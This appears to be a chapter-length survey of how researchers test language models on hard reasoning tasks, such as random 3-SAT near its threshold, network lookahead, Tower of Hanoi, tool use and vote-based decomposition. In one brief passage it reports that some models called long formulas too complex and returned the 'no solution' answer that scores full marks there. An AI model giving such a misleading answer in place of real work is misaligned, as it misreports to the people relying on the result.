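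Much of the rest is conjecture, based on many people's failed attempts to find a faster method. In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) disproved two of the standard conjectures. One was about 3SUM, which asks whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero, and the other was about finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network. Under the conjectures, no algorithm could improve on running times of about n^2 and n^3 by any power of n, however small. The paper gives algorithms with running times of n^1.9992 and n^2.9995. Anthropic's AI model Claude discovered the method and checked the main results in the proof assistant Lean.

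The gain in speed is tiny. For a million numbers, n^1.9992 is about 1% smaller than n^2, and even if both algorithms had the same overhead, the new one would be twice as fast only at about 2^1250 numbers. But the conjectures ruled out any such gain, so it refuted them. The improvement also carried over to many related problems, because researchers had proved over the years that a faster algorithm for one would give a faster algorithm for another. They had used these proofs mainly to argue that all the problems were hard.

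SAT was not among the problems that got faster algorithms. Trying all 2^n assignments takes about 2^n time, and for formulas with clauses of any length, no known algorithm reduces that to even 1.99999^n. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that no such improvement is possible, has not been refuted. As with the two refuted conjectures, the evidence for it is that every attempt to find a faster algorithm had failed so far.

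## Testing language models across the hard region

Conventional solvers do the most work on random 3-SAT near the satisfiability threshold, so testers can check whether a language model's accuracy dips in the same place. Such a dip is weak evidence that the same thing makes these formulas hard for both, because adding clauses to a formula changes several things at once.

### Separate dials for size and density

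Random 3-SAT has two difficulty parameters, the number of variables and the constraint density. Adding clauses to a fixed set of variables raises the density, lengthens the prompt and removes solutions. Adding variables at a fixed density also lengthens the prompt, but keeps the formula roughly as far from the threshold. If a tester raises both parameters together and accuracy falls, the tester can't tell which change caused the drop.

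One way to control for prompt length is to fix the number of clauses. A formula with 220 clauses has a density of 2 if it uses 110 variables, 4.4 if it uses 50, and 10 if it uses 22. The three formulas are about equally long, but only the second is near its threshold. If a model fails only on that one, prompt length does not explain the failure.

But almost every formula of the first kind has a solution, and practically none of the third kind does. A model that always answers "no solution" would score 100% at density 10. Testers should therefore report results for satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas separately, and ask for the solution instead of a yes or no.

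Evaluators should also run a conventional solver on every formula in the test, both to get the correct label and to count conflicts, the dead ends at which the solver has to back up. The solver's success rate can't measure difficulty, because ordinary software solves any formula that fits in a prompt, but the conflict count can differ widely between formulas of the same size and density. If a model fails mostly on formulas with many conflicts, lengthy search is probably part of the reason. If its failures are unrelated to the conflict count, a dip in accuracy near the threshold must have another cause.

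### Menus with up to ten dishes

Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, tested five models on a pool of about 5,000 random formulas with at most ten variables and densities from 1 to 11. They posed some as menu puzzles, in which each variable is a dish and each clause is a person who is content if the order includes a dish they like or leaves out one they dislike. The model had to choose an order that suited everybody, or return empty lists if there was none. In the other format, the model saw the formula itself as lists of numbers. The solver MiniSAT labelled every formula, and a second program counted its solutions.

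GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 did well at low and high densities but fell to about 10% accuracy in the hard region, where worked examples in the prompt did not help. DeepSeek-R1 also lost accuracy near the threshold, but it still did better there than the other four did on easy formulas.

Hazra and colleagues repeated the test on 2-SAT and Horn-SAT, two problems that fast methods always solve. In Horn-SAT, each clause has at most one variable without a "not", so a solver can settle the formula by following forced deductions. R1 was nearly perfect on both problems. The other models' performance dipped around the 2-SAT threshold, at a density of 1, and showed no clear pattern on Horn-SAT.

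The transcripts help explain the gap. R1 searched much like the Davis–Putnam procedure, backing up when it reached a contradiction, whereas GPT-4o assigned values greedily and never backed up. When R1 failed, it had often stopped before trying every branch, overlooked a clause, or treated a value as settled after withdrawing it. Its search was also less orderly on menus than on numbered formulas, although the underlying problem is the same. Hazra and colleagues conclude that R1 shows signs of having learned to reason, while the other models rely on statistical features that are missing in the hard region.

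### Scarce solutions or costly search

Ten variables allow only 1,024 assignments, and on average 1,024 × (7/8)^m of them satisfy a random formula with m clauses.

| Clauses | Density | Average number of solutions | Chance that a random assignment works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 269 | 26% |
| 20 | 2 | 71 | 7% |
| 30 | 3 | 19 | 2% |
| 43 | 4.3 | 3.3 | 0.3% |
| 60 | 6 | 0.3 | 0.03% |
| 110 | 11 | 0.0004 | 0.00004% |

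A model that never searches could show the same dip in accuracy that Hazra and colleagues found. If it wrote down a plausible assignment for short formulas and answered "no solution" for long ones, it would often be right at low density, because solutions are plentiful, and nearly always right at high density, because there are none, but it would do badly in between.

Some models did this. They described long formulas as too complex to solve by hand and returned the empty answer. The instructions reserve that answer for formulas without a solution, and it gets full marks at density 11.

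The four standard models also did better on satisfiable formulas that had more solutions relative to the number of possible assignments, a measure Hazra and colleagues call the "satisfiability ratio". This held both inside and outside the hard region, as one would expect if the models were guessing or assigning values greedily. R1's accuracy hardly changed with the ratio, so a shortage of solutions is a poor explanation for its smaller dip.

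The standard models' dip on 2-SAT is further evidence against extensive search as the main cause, because no 2-SAT formula requires it. Near the thresholds of both 2-SAT and 3-SAT, formulas have few solutions left, and a formula's length no longer predicts whether it has one.

The hard region is also difficult to locate in such small formulas. Hazra and colleagues place it around a density of 4.267, the threshold for very large formulas, but with ten variables the share of solvable formulas doesn't fall to half until about 4.8. For three variables, the smallest size in their data, the share can be calculated exactly. Only eight different clauses exist, and each rules out a different one of the eight assignments, so a formula has no solution only if it contains all eight clauses. With randomly drawn clauses, 86% of three-variable formulas still have a solution at 13 clauses (density 4.3),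 and about half still do at 19 or 20 (density 6.5). A pool of formulas with three to ten variables therefore has no single threshold.

MiniSAT's running time peaked near the threshold and then fell, but R1's thinking tokens rose with density and stayed high where almost no formula has a solution. Hazra and colleagues suggest that R1 tried several strategies before concluding that there was no answer. Prompt length may also matter, since R1 wrote more when the input was longer. The experiment is good evidence that R1 searched and that the standard models mostly did not, but it doesn't show that computationally demanding search caused the dip.

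### Comparing models with a solver, formula by formula

Near the threshold of random 3-SAT, density and the amount of search required rise together. Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, separated them with formulas built from networks. Each link in a network is a variable, and each point requires either an odd or an even number of its links to be true. Verma made an odd number of points require an odd count, so the counts of true links at all the points would have to add up to an odd total. But each true link joins two points and is counted twice, so the total is always even and none of the formulas has a solution.

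Some of the networks were ladders, and the others were expanders, which are randomly wired networks with no weakly connected parts. Both kinds give formulas with a density of about 2.67. Solvers that learn new clauses from dead ends can work through a ladder piece by piece, but they need exponentially many steps on large expanders. At about 60 variables, the solver Glucose had a median of 117 conflicts on ladders and 5,550 on expanders. Five other solvers also had more trouble with the larger expanders.

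Three standard language models had to say whether each formula was satisfiable:

| Type of formula | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, with a solution | 92% | 100% | 38% |
| Ladder, no solution | 38% | 22% | 47% |
| Expander, no solution | 18% | 53% | 30% |
| Random, no solution | 27% | 0% | 2% |

Two of the three models did better on ladders than on expanders, as all three should have if the amount of search required determined accuracy. Llama 4 did much worse on ladders, and the average difference was only 1.7 percentage points. Of the three kinds of unsatisfiable formula in the table, the random ones had the fewest conflicts, yet two of the models got almost all of those formulas wrong.

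These results are less surprising than Verma's title suggests. Llama 4's scores on random formulas match those of a model that always answers "satisfiable". A hard search can't slow down a model that doesn't search, so we can learn little from the experiment about reasoning models that do. The yes-or-no format adds to the problem. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) also questions whether accuracy and similar classification scores can measure reasoning on SAT formulas.

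All six of Verma's solvers learn clauses from conflicts, and expanders are hard for that method in particular. Gaussian elimination easily solves both ladders and expanders, because the odd-or-even requirements are linear equations of the kind found in XORSAT. A tester should try at least two kinds of solver before calling an instance hard for solvers in general.

Verma also used formulas that describe an impossible task, putting pigeons into separate holes when there is one hole too few. Renaming the variables and shuffling the clauses doesn't change the logic, but it cut Llama 3.3's accuracy from 100% to 6.7%. The model had probably recognised the usual way of writing these formulas. Llama 4 got none of the originals right and 6.7% of the shuffled versions. This check takes almost no effort, and testers can apply it to any constraint puzzle.

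Verma also measured how many tokens a reasoning model used. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, the model ran out on all 28 random unsatisfiable formulas on which it did not abstain, although Glucose solved this type easily. It also used more tokens on ladders than on expanders, but that difference disappeared with a limit of about 32,000. As with R1, the length of the model's thinking poorly predicted how much work a solver would need.

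### Lookahead and branching in networks

Choosing the wrong difficulty parameter can also make a test look harder than it is. The NLGraph benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a path connects two points in a network, and its difficulty levels are based on the number of points. On its hard set, o3-mini scored 99% and R1 96%. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) showed that these networks are so densely linked that the average path has fewer than two steps.

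They instead used lookahead, the number of rounds of breadth-first search needed to determine the first step of the path. Suppose point 5 leads to points 3 and 4, point 3 leads to 6, and point 4 leads to 1. To get from 5 to 6, a solver must search two rounds ahead to determine that 3 is the right first step. A long chain with no side routes has a lookahead of only 1, because there is never a choice to make. A second parameter, branching, is the number of links that leave the starting point.

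The team generated ten networks for each combination of 2, 4, 8 or 16 branches with lookaheads from 2 to 800, and asked each model for the full path. Every model's accuracy dropped abruptly to about zero, at smaller lookaheads when there were more branches. The drop came at larger lookaheads for R1 and o3-mini, roughly 100 to 200, than for the standard models V3 and GPT-4o. The full o3 model, which the team could afford to test only at lookaheads of 300 and 512, scored 10% with two branches and zero with more. With only ten networks per combination, a score of zero is compatible with a true success rate of one in five.

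R1 and o3-mini rarely reached their token limit, so Rameshkumar and colleagues are right that a shortage of tokens doesn't explain the cliff. They attribute it to limited reasoning, but their control experiments suggest that much of the difficulty was in looking up links. Accuracy also collapsed on long chains, which require no search. When the team listed a chain's links in the order of travel, all the models were nearly perfect. With a shuffled list, a model has to find the right link among hundreds at every step, and one mistake makes the whole path wrong.

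R1's transcripts support this reading. In 15 of 20 cases where it wrongly reported that there was no path, it had overlooked a link in the middle of the route, and in the other five it had missed a link leading out of the starting point. After that, it usually continued correctly along the wrong branch. These errors look more like slips that accumulate over a long task than a failure to search, although a larger lookahead requires both more search and more link lookups.

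The team also turned the networks into logic puzzles, with facts such as "if someone is a cat, then they are a mammal", and asked only for the next step of a proof. R1 and o3 began to fail at lookaheads between 10 and 64. Their accuracy did not fall to zero because guessing among B branches is right 1/B of the time, or 50% with two branches, so the usual definition of the collapse point doesn't work here. Testers can correct for guessing by rescaling accuracy a to (a − 1/B)/(1 − 1/B), which turns 60% with two branches into 20%.

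Rameshkumar and colleagues measured lookahead in large knowledge graphs, citation networks and other collections to see where real tasks fall. In one big knowledge graph and in a pooled set of 24 other collections, the 99th percentile of lookahead was 100, so nearly all pairs of points were within the range that the reasoning models could handle. Mathematical proofs looked less favourable. In the NaturalProofs collection, the median proof had 16 lines and a quarter had 32 or more, which is where the models began to fail on the logic puzzles.

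However, the percentiles for networks describe random pairs of points, and people don't ask questions at random. The comparison with proofs is even weaker, because the number of lines in a finished proof doesn't measure how far ahead someone had to look to find it. A model that fails to reason through 32 made-up facts may still complete a 32-line proof whose steps follow familiar patterns.

### Why a sudden drop says little about the method

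Utsho and colleagues also included graph colouring among their nine puzzles. All six models did well on it through level 3, but only Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro kept high accuracy at the middle levels. It's difficult to relate this result, or the team's satisfiability results, to the hard region, because each level combines size, density and search into one number.

The level descriptions also include the expected result. Level 3 is where "systematic errors begin to appear", and level 5 is "beyond typical LRM capacity" (LRM stands for large reasoning model). The steepest average fall came between levels 3 and 4, but its steepness depends on how far apart the team placed those levels. The satisfiability grader accepts only an assignment that satisfies every clause, so a model would fail any formula that has no solution, even if it correctly said so. A conventional solver would show whether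 the test included any such formulas.

Like the p^L formula, exact solvers contradict the team's hypothesis that an abrupt collapse points to pattern matching. Suppose a solver's running time doubles with every 20 extra variables, and at each size the hardest formula takes four times as long as the easiest. If the tester stops every run after an hour, the solver will go from solving every formula to solving none within 40 variables, even though it follows the same correct algorithm throughout. If the fall begins at 400 variables, that is a 10% increase in size.

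Guessing, on the other hand, can produce a gentle slope, because the chance that a random assignment satisfies a 3-SAT formula shrinks by one-eighth with each new clause. Under the hypothesis, the exact solver would count as a pattern matcher and the guesser as a reasoner. Transcripts, solver counts and shuffled versions of the same instance are better evidence of how a model works than the shape of its accuracy curve.

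### Testing the claim of a phase transition

In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) compare the failure of AI agents to water boiling. Their agents moved objects between rooms, navigated past locked doors or ran chains of software tools, while a simulator recorded the true state of the world. Song and Cai varied the number of things an agent had to track (state size) and the number of conditions on its actions (state dependency).

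In the object-moving task, Claude Haiku 4.5 always succeeded at state size 5, did worse at 10 and always failed at 20 and 40. The main test had 100 runs for each of 16 combinations, so the drop is not in doubt. A finer scan put the critical state size at about 14 for Haiku, 15.6 for GPT-4o, 18.9 for GPT-4o mini and 9.8 for Llama 3 70B. Song and Cai write that stronger models reach the boundary later, but GPT-4o mini had a higher critical size than the larger GPT-4o.

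By the strict definition, a phase transition becomes sharper as the system grows. Researchers can check this in random 3-SAT because they can vary density and size independently. In the agent experiment, the main variable is the size of the task, so researchers cannot increase size separately to see whether the curve sharpens. Song and Cai acknowledge this and say they use "phase transition" only for a pattern on a finite grid.

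Even that looser definition depends on the spacing of the grid. It requires a large drop in success between neighbouring values, which are 5, 10, 20 and 40 in the main test, so the same smooth curve can pass or fail depending on how far apart the values are. The choice of task also favoured a drop. Song and Cai picked the object-moving task for their main test after a pilot in which only it met all their criteria, including a fall of at least 20 points between neighbouring levels of state dependency. The other two tasks also showed steep falls, though, so selection can't explain the whole pattern.

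They argue that accumulated errors would make performance decline gradually. To count as a cliff, a drop had to be significantly larger than 30 points. That threshold rules out the simplest version of accumulated errors, in which the number of chances to go wrong is proportional to state size. Doubling the size then squares the success rate, which lowers it by at most 25 points (from 50% to 25%). But a larger world may also take more steps to deal with. If the chances to go wrong grow with the square of the state size, doubling the size raises the success rate to the fourth power, so 63% becomes 16%. Errors that build up as in Raju and Netrapalli's formula can also cause drops of more than 30 points.

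In 71% to 78% of the failed runs near the cliff for which both times were available, the agent's record of the world became unreliable before its first invalid action, typically two steps earlier. The agent was therefore often choosing actions based on an inaccurate record. For Haiku in the object-moving task, the match between the record and the true state fell from 84% three steps before the invalid action to 68%, 51% and then 39%. This decline was gradual, even though the success rate fell steeply as state size increased.

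For a stricter test, a tester could measure a model's accuracy on random 3-SAT with 20, 40 and 80 variables and check whether accuracy falls more steeply with density as the number of variables grows. All the formulas would need to have solutions. Otherwise, a model that always answers "no solution" would show a phase transition, because its accuracy would equal the share of formulas that have none.

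### Search that lingers near wrong answers

Some models reason without writing text. They start from an arbitrary list of numbers, called a latent state, update it repeatedly until it stops changing, and then convert it into an answer. Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, studied four such designs on Sudoku, mazes, a number game and visual puzzles. They ran each model on the same puzzle from many starting states and mapped how long each state took to stop changing.

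On easy puzzles, neighbouring starting states had similar running times. On hard ones, the map of running times became a fractal, with fast and slow starts mixed at ever smaller scales, so a tiny change at the start could make a run many times longer. The slow runs detoured past almost correct answers, such as a Sudoku grid with a repeated digit or a maze route that ended at a wall. Mathematically, these are saddle points, which attract the state from some directions and push it away in others. The model left them only after a long delay.

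Lai and colleagues connect this to how constrained the puzzle is. If a wall blocks one of a maze's two routes, that route is no longer a solution, but most of it still looks like one. A solver may follow it to the wall before turning back. Near a satisfiability threshold, a problem has few solutions left and many such near-solutions, as Cheeseman and colleagues also saw in their Hamilton-circuit searches. This could cause cliffs, because a model that is only slow on hard puzzles will appear to fail on them if the tester limits the number of updates.

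The evidence comes from small specialised models, and the link to constrainedness is an interpretation, since constraint density was not varied at a fixed size. One experiment also casts doubt on whether the delays measure the hardness of the problem itself. In it, a small model learned to solve eight linear equations in eight unknowns, using arithmetic in which only the remainder after division by 3 counts. Early in training, the model settled quickly on answers that were mostly wrong. After about 150,000 training steps, it suddenly began to find correct answers, and the fractal patterns appeared at the same time. The instability came only from the unknowns that require several steps of elimination. A conventional algorithm solves linear equations easily at any density, so long detours can arise from the method a model has learned even when the problem has no hard region.

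## Changing one condition at a time: effort, algorithms, tools and decomposition

A failure can come from the puzzle or from the way a model works on it. To tell these apart, testers can keep the puzzle fixed and change one condition of the test, such as how long the model thinks or whether it can run code. If the collapse point moves to larger puzzles, the old condition was part of the limit. If the collapse point stays the same but accuracy falls more gradually, the condition probably affected only some attempts. An unchanged curve is harder to interpret, because the condition may not matter or the change may not have affected the model's behaviour, as when a tester raises a token limit the model never came close to reaching.

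### Why models thought less about harder puzzles

In the Apple experiment, thinking tokens rose with puzzle size, peaked near the collapse point and then fell, even though the models were mostly well below their token limit. Shojaee and colleagues saw this in most combinations of model and puzzle, and took it as a sign of a basic limit on how far these models can scale up their thinking.

There are at least three other explanations. The first is that the models give up. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, compare them to a person who sees that a puzzle is too much to do mentally and sensibly stops trying. They suggest, without experimental evidence, that models may have learned this in training. The second is that models learned to be brief. If long attempts at very hard problems rarely earned a reward, training would not have taught models to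 make them. The third is that a model may commit to a wrong answer early and stop looking for a better one.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking text gives some support to early commitment as an explanation for the drop in tokens. On the largest puzzles, the text contained no correct solution, and the model often settled on a wrong one early. But Shojaee and colleagues also report that it then wasted the rest of its thinking on that answer, which should keep the token count up. The drop was indeed mildest for Claude, and it was steepest for o3-mini, whose thinking text the team could not see.

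Testers can separate these explanations by making the model work for longer, for instance with a higher effort setting, and by collecting many fresh attempts. Raising the token limit can't separate them, because the models were not using all the tokens they already had.

| Explanation | If the model works for longer | If it makes many fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|
| It gives up | collapse moves to larger puzzles | still close to zero |
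| It has learned to be brief | collapse moves to larger puzzles | little change |
| It commits early to an error | little change | occasional successes |

For example, if one attempt in 20 avoids the early error and succeeds, 50 attempts will include at least one success 92% of the time. The table does not distinguish giving up from learned brevity, but transcripts may, because a model often writes that the task is too long when it gives up.

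Shojaee and colleagues let standard and reasoning models attempt each puzzle repeatedly, gave both the same total number of tokens, and counted a puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeded. Neither kind of model solved any of the hardest puzzles, whatever the total. This is evidence that early errors don't fully explain the failures, at least at those sizes.

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) prompted twelve models for more effort on a different puzzle, which requires rearranging a row of 8, 12 or 16 items into a given order by swapping neighbours. Encouraging longer reasoning raised accuracy by only 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points, while telling the models the length of the shortest solution raised it by 3.6 to 6.9 points. Insufficient effort is therefore unlikely to be the main problem on this puzzle, although a tester should also count tokens to confirm that the encouragement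 made the models reason for longer.

More reasoning can also make a model less accurate. *Limited Reasoning Space* (2026) gives an example where a model answers correctly after a moderate amount of reasoning, but in a longer chain it makes an error at the fourth step and later steps amplify it. So if accuracy falls when a tester forces more effort, the drop doesn't show that the model had enough time to begin with.

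### Giving the model the algorithm

Shojaee and colleagues also added a solution method to the prompt, which for Tower of Hanoi was the standard recursive procedure. They expected this to help, since following a method should take less computation than finding one. The models still collapsed at about the same number of disks, and the team concluded that the models have trouble carrying out logical steps, not just finding them.

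That conclusion is reasonable for Hanoi, but supplying the algorithm adds little evidence for it. Models could already write a correct program for the puzzle when asked, so the prompt supplied only what they could already produce. If execution was already the problem, the collapse point should stay the same.

Critics made this point, so the team repeated the test with Checker Jumping, whose solution is less familiar. The collapse point again hardly moved. But the algorithm in that prompt is a backtracking search, which tries each checker in turn and goes back whenever it gets stuck. With two checkers a side, a model that followed it exactly would visit six positions that cannot lead to the solution before completing the eight-move solution. The model would still have to search and remember where to return to, so this result does not separate planning from execution.

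The prompts in *LEAD* come closer to doing so. For Checker Jumping, they give a direct rule: make any legal move that does not create one of a few losing patterns. The model must also write out the new position after each move, so evaluators can tell whether it chose the wrong move or misapplied the right one. In Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini mostly chose wrong moves. In Checker Jumping, it mostly chose correctly but then copied the board wrongly, often omitting one red checker from a long row. GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue checker.

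Hanoi disks have numbers, which makes them easier to keep track of than a row of identical letters. *LEAD* suggests numbering the checkers too, but doesn't test this. The experiment would be easy to run, and if numbering the checkers moved the collapse point, part of the apparent limit on reasoning would be a difficulty with copying repeated symbols.

### Letting the model run code

In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) tested the same models with and without code on a task the models were very unlikely to have seen before. ("OOD" means out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data.) The task is to reconstruct a hidden logical circuit one part at a time.

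The circuit is a list of terms. Each term has its own on-off switch and uses three of twelve shared inputs, which are each 0 or 1. A term fires if its switch is on and its three inputs are all 1. The circuit outputs 1 if an odd number of terms fire and 0 otherwise. The model sees the first g terms, where g is the depth, along with 32 examples of switches, inputs and outputs. In every example, the next term's switch is on and all later ones are off. The model has to name the next term's three inputs, which it can work out as follows:

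1. In each example, count how many of the known terms fire.
2. If the count is odd, flip the circuit's output. The result is 1 exactly when the unknown term fires.
3. Find the three inputs that fit all 32 results.

Suppose exactly one known term fires in an example and the output is 0. The known terms alone would give 1, so the unknown term must have fired too, and its three inputs must all be 1 in that example. There are 220 possible sets of three inputs, so a guess is right less than 0.5% of the time.

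About half of the known terms are switched on in each example, so the model has to check roughly 240 terms at depth 15 and 4,000 at depth 255. Depth here measures the bookkeeping needed for one answer, whereas in Hanoi it is the number of moves in the answer.

Koplow and colleagues ran Sol 5.6, an OpenAI model, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at high reasoning effort:

| Depth | Sol 5.6 without code | Sol 5.6 with code | Opus 4.8 without code | Opus 4.8 with code |
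|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Four more of Sol's requests with code at depth 255 ended in server errors. Even if they count as failures, its score is 88%. The team tested no depths between 15 and 127, so the collapse without code could occur anywhere in that range.

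With code, the models did not collapse at any depth tested. The prompt was the same in both conditions, and the models understood the task well enough to program a solution, so their limit without code was in doing thousands of small checks in text. Accumulated errors could explain much of that limit. If a single wrong check spoils the answer, a score of 3% at depth 127 implies about one error in 580 checks. The same error rate predicts 66% at depth 15, close to Opus's 6 out of 10. At that rate, Sol would have had less than a 2% chance of scoring 10 out of 10, so it probably made fewer errors per check on the short version.

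A control experiment with two small models, Qwen3 Thinking with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, shows that the tool helped because it executed code. After a model had solved a step at depth 31 by running code, Koplow and colleagues left its program and the results in the conversation, switched off code execution and asked for the next term. The models scored 0.2% and 0.4%, no better than guessing, and three chances to revise did not help. In Apple's Hanoi test, too, having the method in the prompt did not help models that had to carry it out in text.

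The gain did not come from using many more tokens either. At depth 31, the small models used at most about 35% more tokens on average with code than without it, and the 30-billion-parameter model often used fewer.

### A claimed ceiling at 19 to 31 steps

Guo and colleagues argue that the limit without tools comes from the transformer design itself. They define a model's "Deterministic Horizon" as the number of steps in the shortest solution at which its accuracy falls to 50%. On the swapping puzzle, this horizon ranged from 19 steps for Qwen-2.5-7B to 31 for o3-mini. On puzzles that needed more than 20 steps, the twelve models scored 17% to 42% without tools and 76% to 94% with a tool.

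The tool was a solver that finds the exact answer, and the remaining failures came from formatting and copying errors. The higher scores therefore mostly measure whether a model can call a solver and report its answer. The circuit results are better evidence of ability, because those models had to write the program themselves.

The main support for a ceiling comes from an experiment in which Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 worked solutions of the shortest possible length. Its accuracy on the deeper puzzles rose by only 0.9 percentage points. They had predicted a gain of less than 3 points if the limit was architectural and at least 5 if it was not. But they chose those thresholds themselves, and one training run on one small model can't rule out that more training would help. They acknowledge that separating a lack of capacity from a lack of training would take larger models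 and more data.

The theoretical argument also has a gap. Guo and colleagues calculate that one layer of a large transformer could distinguish about 2^18,425 states. A row of 16 items has only about 2^44 arrangements, so by their account total capacity does not limit the models. They propose that the model's attention becomes more diffuse as the text grows, which makes each step less reliable. They measured this spreading and found that it was associated with lower accuracy, but by their estimate it accounts for only about 11% of the rise in errors. The rest would have to come from a related effect that they did not measure.

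Their own error model also leaves much of the fall to ordinary slips. For GPT-4o, it starts with an error rate of 2% per step and adds 0.1 percentage points with each further step. The chance of completing d steps without an error is then about

e^(−0.02d − 0.0005d²)

This gives scores of 78% at 10 steps and 35% at 30, close to the measured 78% and 34%. At GPT-4o's horizon of 22 steps, the constant 2% accounts for nearly two-thirds of the loss on a logarithmic scale. Some of the rest may come from the puzzles' longer rows. A row of eight items never needs more than 28 swaps, so any puzzle that needs more must have 12 or 16 items. Unless testers plot each row length separately, the curve mixes the effects of longer solutions and longer rows.

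The horizon also varied among transformers, from 20 steps for Llama's 8-billion-parameter model to 28 for the 70-billion version. Size alone doesn't determine it, since o3-mini reached 31 steps and the larger o3 reached 29. Guo and colleagues attribute o3-mini's longer horizon to its reasoning strategy. They also note that they ran the reasoning models at medium effort, so those models' true horizons may be longer. The experiments are good evidence that these models lose track within a few dozen steps, but they do little to show that training can't extend that range.

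### Whether a reasoning test should allow tools

Shojaee and colleagues deliberately did not let the models use tools. Programs that solve the four puzzles are well known and probably in the training data, so running one would reveal little about whether a model can work through a new problem. They compare this to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand because the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether they understand the method. They also argue that a model that can't reliably follow a sequence of steps is unlikely to write complex code or coordinate several tools.

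Khan and colleagues reply that banning tools creates an "agentic gap" between what a model can work out and what it can carry out in plain text. They gave o4-mini several River Crossing puzzles without tools, including one with five pairs and a three-seat boat. It failed all but the trivial ones, and sometimes declared solvable puzzles logically impossible. With Python, it solved the five-pair puzzle. It also solved a puzzle with 20 pairs and a four-seat boat, after simulating its first plan and finding that it didn't work.

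Tools did not enable every model to solve the larger puzzles. GPT-4o with Python also solved the puzzles with up to five pairs, using breadth-first search. At 20 pairs it judged a full search infeasible, fell back on a faulty rule of thumb and produced an invalid solution without noticing. GPT-4o and o4-mini differed in whether they checked the plan. A test without tools would not have shown this difference, because without them o4-mini already failed at five pairs.

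This evidence comes from a few chat transcripts and includes no success rates. The 20-pair puzzle is also as repetitive as the four-seat puzzle with 100 pairs that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved. The five-pair puzzle is the better comparison for o4-mini because only the tools changed. Khan and colleagues blame the token limit for the Hanoi collapse, but the collapse began well below that limit.

The circuit results count against Apple's argument that poor step-by-step work predicts poor code. Sol 5.6 and Opus 4.8 got 3% of answers right in text at depth 127, but the programs they wrote almost always worked. The exam comparison is still sound if the question is what a model can do unaided. Khan and colleagues propose testing every model in both modes, which would show what each can do unaided and with a computer.

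### One move per call, with a vote on each

Testers can also break the task into pieces without having the model write code. Meyerson and colleagues did this to get GPT-4.1 mini through the 1,048,575 moves of Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. In each call, the model gave one move and the new position, which a program passed to the next call. At one error per thousand moves, the model would almost certainly go wrong within the first ten thousand, so the system put every move to a vote, requesting replies until one answer led every other by k votes.

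To see how voting changes the error rate, suppose each reply is right with probability p and that all wrong replies agree with one another, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins by k, and swap every vote. Now the wrong answer wins by k. The original sequence had k more right votes than wrong ones, so the swapped one is less likely by a factor of ((1 − p)/p)^k. The same is true of every winning sequence, so

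P(wrong answer wins) / P(right answer wins) = ((1 − p)/p)^k

One of the two answers eventually wins, so these probabilities add up to 1, which gives

P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If 1% of replies are wrong, each vote added to the required lead makes an error about 99 times rarer, so the lead needed for the whole task grows only with the logarithm of its length. The table shows the smallest lead that gives at least a 95% chance of completing all 20 disks.

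| Wrong replies | Lead needed | Errors per move after voting | Chance of completing 20 disks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |
| 1% | 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |
| 10% | 8 | 1 in 43 million | 98% |
| 40% | 42 | 1 in 25 million | 96% |

Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three votes, and the system made no mistakes. Voting is practical here because each reply contains only one move. If a reply covered many moves, independent replies would rarely match completely, and the expected cost would grow exponentially with the number of moves per call.

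The formula assumes that errors are independent, but the model may fail repeatedly on some positions. To reduce this risk, the system discarded any reply that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. About one in ten replies longer than about 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in a thousand shorter ones. Long replies were too rare to affect the average error rate much. The filter mainly helped by reducing the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. When the system repaired bad replies instead of discarding them, that number was far higher than chance would predict. Even with the filter, one move needed 18 rounds of voting.

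This is strong evidence that the Hanoi collapse at seven or eight disks is not caused by an inability to make correct moves. The system supplied a strategy, isolated each move, held votes and filtered replies all at once, so the result doesn't show which change mattered most. The steady error rate per move suggests that isolation was essential.

### Moves on which most votes are wrong

Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. If the model gets a move right 40% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake, requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes lowers its accuracy to 23%, and requiring a lead of ten lowers it to 2%. *LEAD* found a few moves like this in Checker Jumping. The models got them wrong more than half the time, though they were almost never wrong on most moves.

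Working one move at a time makes such errors permanent. Each call sees only the current position, so once the system accepts a wrong board, later calls have no earlier record to compare it with. *LEAD* calls this the "no-recovery bottleneck", and its remedy is to look ahead. If the first replies for a move all agree, the system accepts the answer. Otherwise, the model writes out the next eight moves, starting both from the current position and from the one before it. The system rejects any sequence that contradicts the move already made and takes a vote among the rest.

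| Model | Checkers a side | One move per call | With voting | With lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

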